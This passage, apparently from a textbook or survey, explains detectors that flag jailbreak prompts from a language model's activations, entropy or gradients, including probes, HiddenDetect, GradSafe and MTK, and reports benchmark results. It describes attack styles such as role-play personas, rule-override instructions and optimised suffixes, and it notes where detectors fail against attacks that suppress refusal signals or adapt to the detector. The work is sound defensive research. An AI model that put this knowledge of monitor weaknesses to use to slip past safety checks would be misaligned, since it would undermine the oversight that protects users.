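Attackers usually try to make a language model give an answer it has learned to refuse, rather than a wrong label. Researchers call a prompt written for this purpose a jailbreak. A person or another model has to judge whether the jailbreak worked by checking whether the answer is harmful.

A jailbreak does not have to stay close to an original prompt. An attacker may surround a request with a page of role-play, translate it, or append a string of characters found by a search program. Tramèr's theorem therefore does not apply as stated, because it depends on the distance between the original and the altered input.

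A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of activations for every token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the latest token's activations by an "unembedding" matrix to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The model adds a token to the text and repeats the process, so a detector gets new signals at every token and can act before or during the answer. Low softmax confidence is a poor sign of an adversarial prompt because many different words can follow most phrases.

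Most jailbreaks contain a harmful request, so a detector may react to the topic rather than the attack. A test can't distinguish these two cases if all its clean prompts are routine requests. Harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as a shopkeeper asking how shoplifters work, make a harder test.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest trained detector on hidden activations. It is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer, so it turns a weighted sum into a probability:

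p = σ(w·h + b),  σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, and the operator fits w and b on examples labelled harmful or harmless. For example, with two activations, h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. A real layer has thousands of activations, but the model has already computed them, so the probe adds very little computation.

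*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. Each training label applies to a whole exchange between user and model, but the probe has to score each token while the model is still writing, so a single odd token could stop a harmless answer. To prevent this, the probe averages its sums over the last few tokens before applying σ. If four successive sums are −3, −2, 5 and −4, the third alone gives a probability of 0.99, while the average of −1 gives 0.27.

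A modified training loss gives more weight to the tokens that best show whether an exchange is harmful, so the probe can treat the opening of a text as harmless even if a later part makes the whole exchange harmful.

### Probes on production traffic

Anthropic's system has two stages. A linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses extra computation but does not block an answer, so the first stage can have a low threshold for flagging an exchange.

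In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, whereas the previous generation had refused 0.38%. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so false alarms were at most 0.05% of traffic. This figure is for the whole system and doesn't show how many false alarms the probe would raise on its own.

The system with probes used less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every exchange, and an eighth as much as a two-stage system without probes. The previous generation had added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, and the single large classifier used about 50% more than that. If the 23% still holds for newer models, the system with probes adds about 1%.

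*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that such classifiers need little compute because of the same reuse of features. The alternative is to process the full output with another language model.

### Similarity to refusals

A probe needs labelled examples to find its weights. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, instead measure how strongly the model's activations point towards a refusal. They designed the method for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. It works in four steps:

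1. The operator collects words that are common in the model's refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and marks them with ones in a vector r that has a zero for every other token in the vocabulary.
2. At each layer, the detector multiplies the activations of the prompt's last token by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the final one. This gives a vector of logits hₗ.
3. It computes the cosine similarity Fₗ = hₗ·r / (‖hₗ‖ ‖r‖).
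4. It adds up Fₗ over a range of layers and flags the prompt if the total is too high.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "sorry", "cannot", "sure" and "the", and the refusal vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). Logits of (3, 1, −1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the refusal vector, and logits of (−1, 0, 3, 1) have a similarity of −0.21.

To choose the layers, the operator runs a few safe and unsafe prompts and measures how much higher Fₗ is on the unsafe ones. The chosen range runs from the first to the last layer where this difference is larger than at the final layer.

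The average AUROC on four sets of harmful text and image prompts was 0.922 for the vision-language model LLaVA, 0.903 for CogVLM and 0.826 for Qwen-VL. However, jailbreaks are meant to prevent refusals, and Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weaker and peaked in later layers when a request came as a jailbreak instead of directly. Attacks also succeeded more often when the peak came later, so the score may be least informative for the most effective attacks.

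### Internal traces in eight models

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (February 2026), Kadali and Papalexakis looked for signs of jailbreaking that don't depend on refusals. They compared eight models: three base models trained only to predict text, three versions trained to follow instructions, one "abliterated" model with its safety training disabled, and Mamba, which uses a different architecture.

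For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-dimensional array, with one dimension for the prompts, one for the token positions and one for the activations. They then approximated every entry by a sum of 20 products:

xₙₜⱼ ≈ Σᵣ aₙᵣ bₜᵣ cⱼᵣ

The 20 numbers aₙᵣ summarise prompt n. By comparison, a prompt with 100 tokens and 4,096 activations per token has 409,600 values in one layer. Kadali and Papalexakis used the 20 numbers in a small classifier to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts in a public dataset, and they report consistently high F1 scores for all eight models.

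The separation appeared in early layers and in base models with no safety training. The classifiers may therefore be detecting the style of the prompts, many of which contain instructions to adopt a persona or ignore the model's rules. Such classifiers would still be useful against similar prompts, but the data contained no attacks found by automated optimisation, which can look quite different.

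A second experiment used the signal to interfere with the abliterated LLaMA 3.1 8B model. The system skipped every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still got a proper answer. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks, and 92 benign prompts still got a proper answer.

These figures are success rates for the intervention, not detection rates. Incoherent output counted as blocking a jailbreak. Kadali and Papalexakis also give no matching figure for the model without the intervention, so some of the 78 blocked jailbreaks might have failed anyway. Most of the 22 that got through used personas or role-play.

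### Entropy across the prompt

A single run of a language model gives the predictive entropy at every token of a prompt, whereas Monte Carlo dropout estimates it from repeated runs. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (June 2026) measured predictive entropy at eight depths in each of three models. As in HiddenDetect, they applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate layers, which gives each layer its own next-token probabilities and therefore its own entropy.

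They compared averages of these values with measures of their trend. One trend measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps between consecutive tokens in which entropy moves in a chosen direction. Another, Kendall's τ, is the share of token pairs in which the later token has higher entropy minus the share in which it has lower entropy.

For example, the sequences (5, 4, 4.5, 3, 2) and (3, 5, 2, 4.5, 4) contain the same values, so both have a mean of 3.7. In the first, nine of the ten pairs fall and one rises, so τ is −0.8. In the second, five pairs rise and five fall, so τ is 0. Of the four steps between consecutive values, three go down in the first sequence and two in the second.

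The table gives AUROCs averaged over six pairings of harmful and benign datasets:

| Measure | Depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | About 69% | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Monotonicity | Last layer | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.656 |
| Kendall's τ | About 69% | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Kendall's τ | Last layer | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.553 |
| Mean entropy | About 69% | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
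| Mean entropy | Last layer | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |

At 69% depth, monotonicity separates the prompts better than mean entropy in all three models. Both trend measures are weaker at the last layer, although the drop is tiny for Qwen3. On Llama and Qwen3, mean entropy at the last layer does better than Kendall's τ at any of the eight depths, and it needs only the model's ordinary output. Nikolenko and colleagues' conclusion that averages carry little information therefore doesn't hold at every depth.

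The values in the table may be slightly too high. None of the layer-by-layer results is below 0.5, which suggests that each measure was scored in whichever direction worked better. When the direction was fixed in advance for each model, Kendall's τ at Gemma's last layer scored 0.458. The direction also differs between models, since entropy tended to fall across harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3 but to rise in Gemma.

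Nikolenko and colleagues took the harmful prompts from collections of harmful requests and did not check whether the models would have answered them. When they used harmless prompts on sensitive subjects as the clean group, the average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen3 and 0.44 on Gemma. At these values, the measure usually scored the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

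Prompt length may explain part of this. A model's uncertainty often falls as it reads more context, and this initial fall may take up most of a short prompt. One of the harmless prompts, a one-sentence question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, had a τ of −0.67 on Llama. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy but leave a comparison with simple length-based scores to future work.

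### GradSafe

For images, the gradient gets shorter when the model is confident, but its direction can still be informative. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the direction to detect jailbreaks. It pairs every prompt with the answer "Sure" to give the loss a target, then computes the gradient of −log p("Sure") with respect to the weights.

The operator computes this gradient for two harmful and two safe reference prompts. In Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, cutting the gradient matrices into rows and columns gives about 2.5 million slices. For each slice, the average over the harmful prompts is the reference pattern. The operator keeps a slice if its average cosine similarity to this pattern is higher for the harmful prompts than for the safe ones by more than 1. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the safe prompts' gradients in these slices must on average point partly the opposite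 way. About 200,000 slices pass, and Xie and colleagues call the weights in them safety-critical.

A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradient slices and the reference pattern. A second version, GradSafe-Adapt, trains a logistic regression on these similarities.

The gradient at the logits suggests why this can work. It is p − 1 for "Sure" and p for every other token, where p is that token's probability. Suppose that the model can begin its answer with "Sure", "Sorry" or "The":

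| Prompt | Probabilities | Gradient at the logits | Cosine with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model refuses | (0.01, 0.95, 0.04) | (−0.99, 0.95, 0.04) | 1 |
| Another such request | (0.02, 0.90, 0.08) | (−0.98, 0.90, 0.08) | 0.999 |
| Ordinary question | (0.10, 0.02, 0.88) | (−0.90, 0.02, 0.88) | 0.55 |
| Jailbreak that works | (0.30, 0.05, 0.65) | (−0.70, 0.05, 0.65) | 0.58 |

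The two refused requests have nearly the same gradient because the model is about to generate "Sorry" in both cases. A jailbreak that removes the refusal gives a gradient much like that of an ordinary question. GradSafe may therefore have the same weakness as HiddenDetect, at least at the output, though earlier layers could add other information.

In the original tests, GradSafe had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, which is better, than Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 trained to recognise unsafe text. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the true positive rate. GradSafe scored 0.755 against 0.635 on real user prompts, and 0.936 against 0.889 on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. At the chosen threshold on XSTest, GradSafe had a recall of 95% and a precision of 85.6%, which implies that it flagged about 13%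 of the safe prompts.

Later results for GradSafe are mixed. Jiang and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80 for it on their three vision-language models, below HiddenDetect on each. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the AUROC of GradSafe-Adapt on LLaVA ranged from 0.06 to 1.00 across five attacks, with an average of 0.73.

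### Layer trajectories

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) track a prompt's activations through all the layers of the model. They expect a jailbreak's activations to lie near those of harmful requests in some layers, then move towards those of benign prompts in later layers as the attack takes effect.

The MTK detector stores the activations of 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. If the ten nearest references are all benign, the average is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If they are all harmful, the average is at least 15.5. Ranks don't depend on the scale of the distances, so the values are comparable across layers.

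The list of ranks, one per layer, is the prompt's trajectory. An isolation forest then scores how unusual the trajectory is by repeatedly dividing the data at random and giving high scores to points that end up alone after few divisions. The forest trains only on benign trajectories, so the detector needs no jailbreaks, though it does need harmful requests for its reference set.

Zhang and colleagues compared MTK with seven other detectors on four models and ten blind attacks. SelfDefend, listed in the table, uses a separate language model to judge the prompt.

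| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna | Lowest single AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.835 |
| SelfDefend | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.618 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.789 | 0.895 | 0.088 |
| GradSafe | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.380 | 0.012 |

MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. GradSafe did best on Llama-2, the model used to develop it, but did worse than chance on Mistral and Vicuna. HiddenDetect and GradSafe both had their lowest AUROC on the SAA attack, though on different models. Both detectors scored almost every SAA prompt as safer than an ordinary one, as expected if the attack suppresses signs of refusal.

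On vision-language models the advantage was smaller. MTK's average AUROC was 0.940 on LLaVA and 0.924 on Qwen-VL, against 0.928 and 0.878 for HiddenDetect.

Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, with each detector's threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. MTK flagged 2% of the sensitive prompts, HiddenDetect 6%, GradSafe 9% and SelfDefend 55%. But MTK's reference set included 200 prompts from the same collection as the sensitive test prompts. When the other detectors also got examples from that collection, their rates fell to 4%, 8% and 26%, so part of MTK's advantage came from its data.

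Several activation detectors have been defeated by attackers who knew how they worked. MTK did better when its developers tested it against attacks that took the detector into account, still catching 76% of them on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. But LID, which also relies on nearest neighbours, passed its developers' test too, and other researchers later showed that high-confidence adversarial examples evade it.

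MTK's detection rate depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator accepts. It was tested against GCG, an attack that optimises a string of characters added to the request. MTK caught 93% of blind GCG examples at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, only about 16% of the alarms would be real if one prompt in 1,000 were such an attack.
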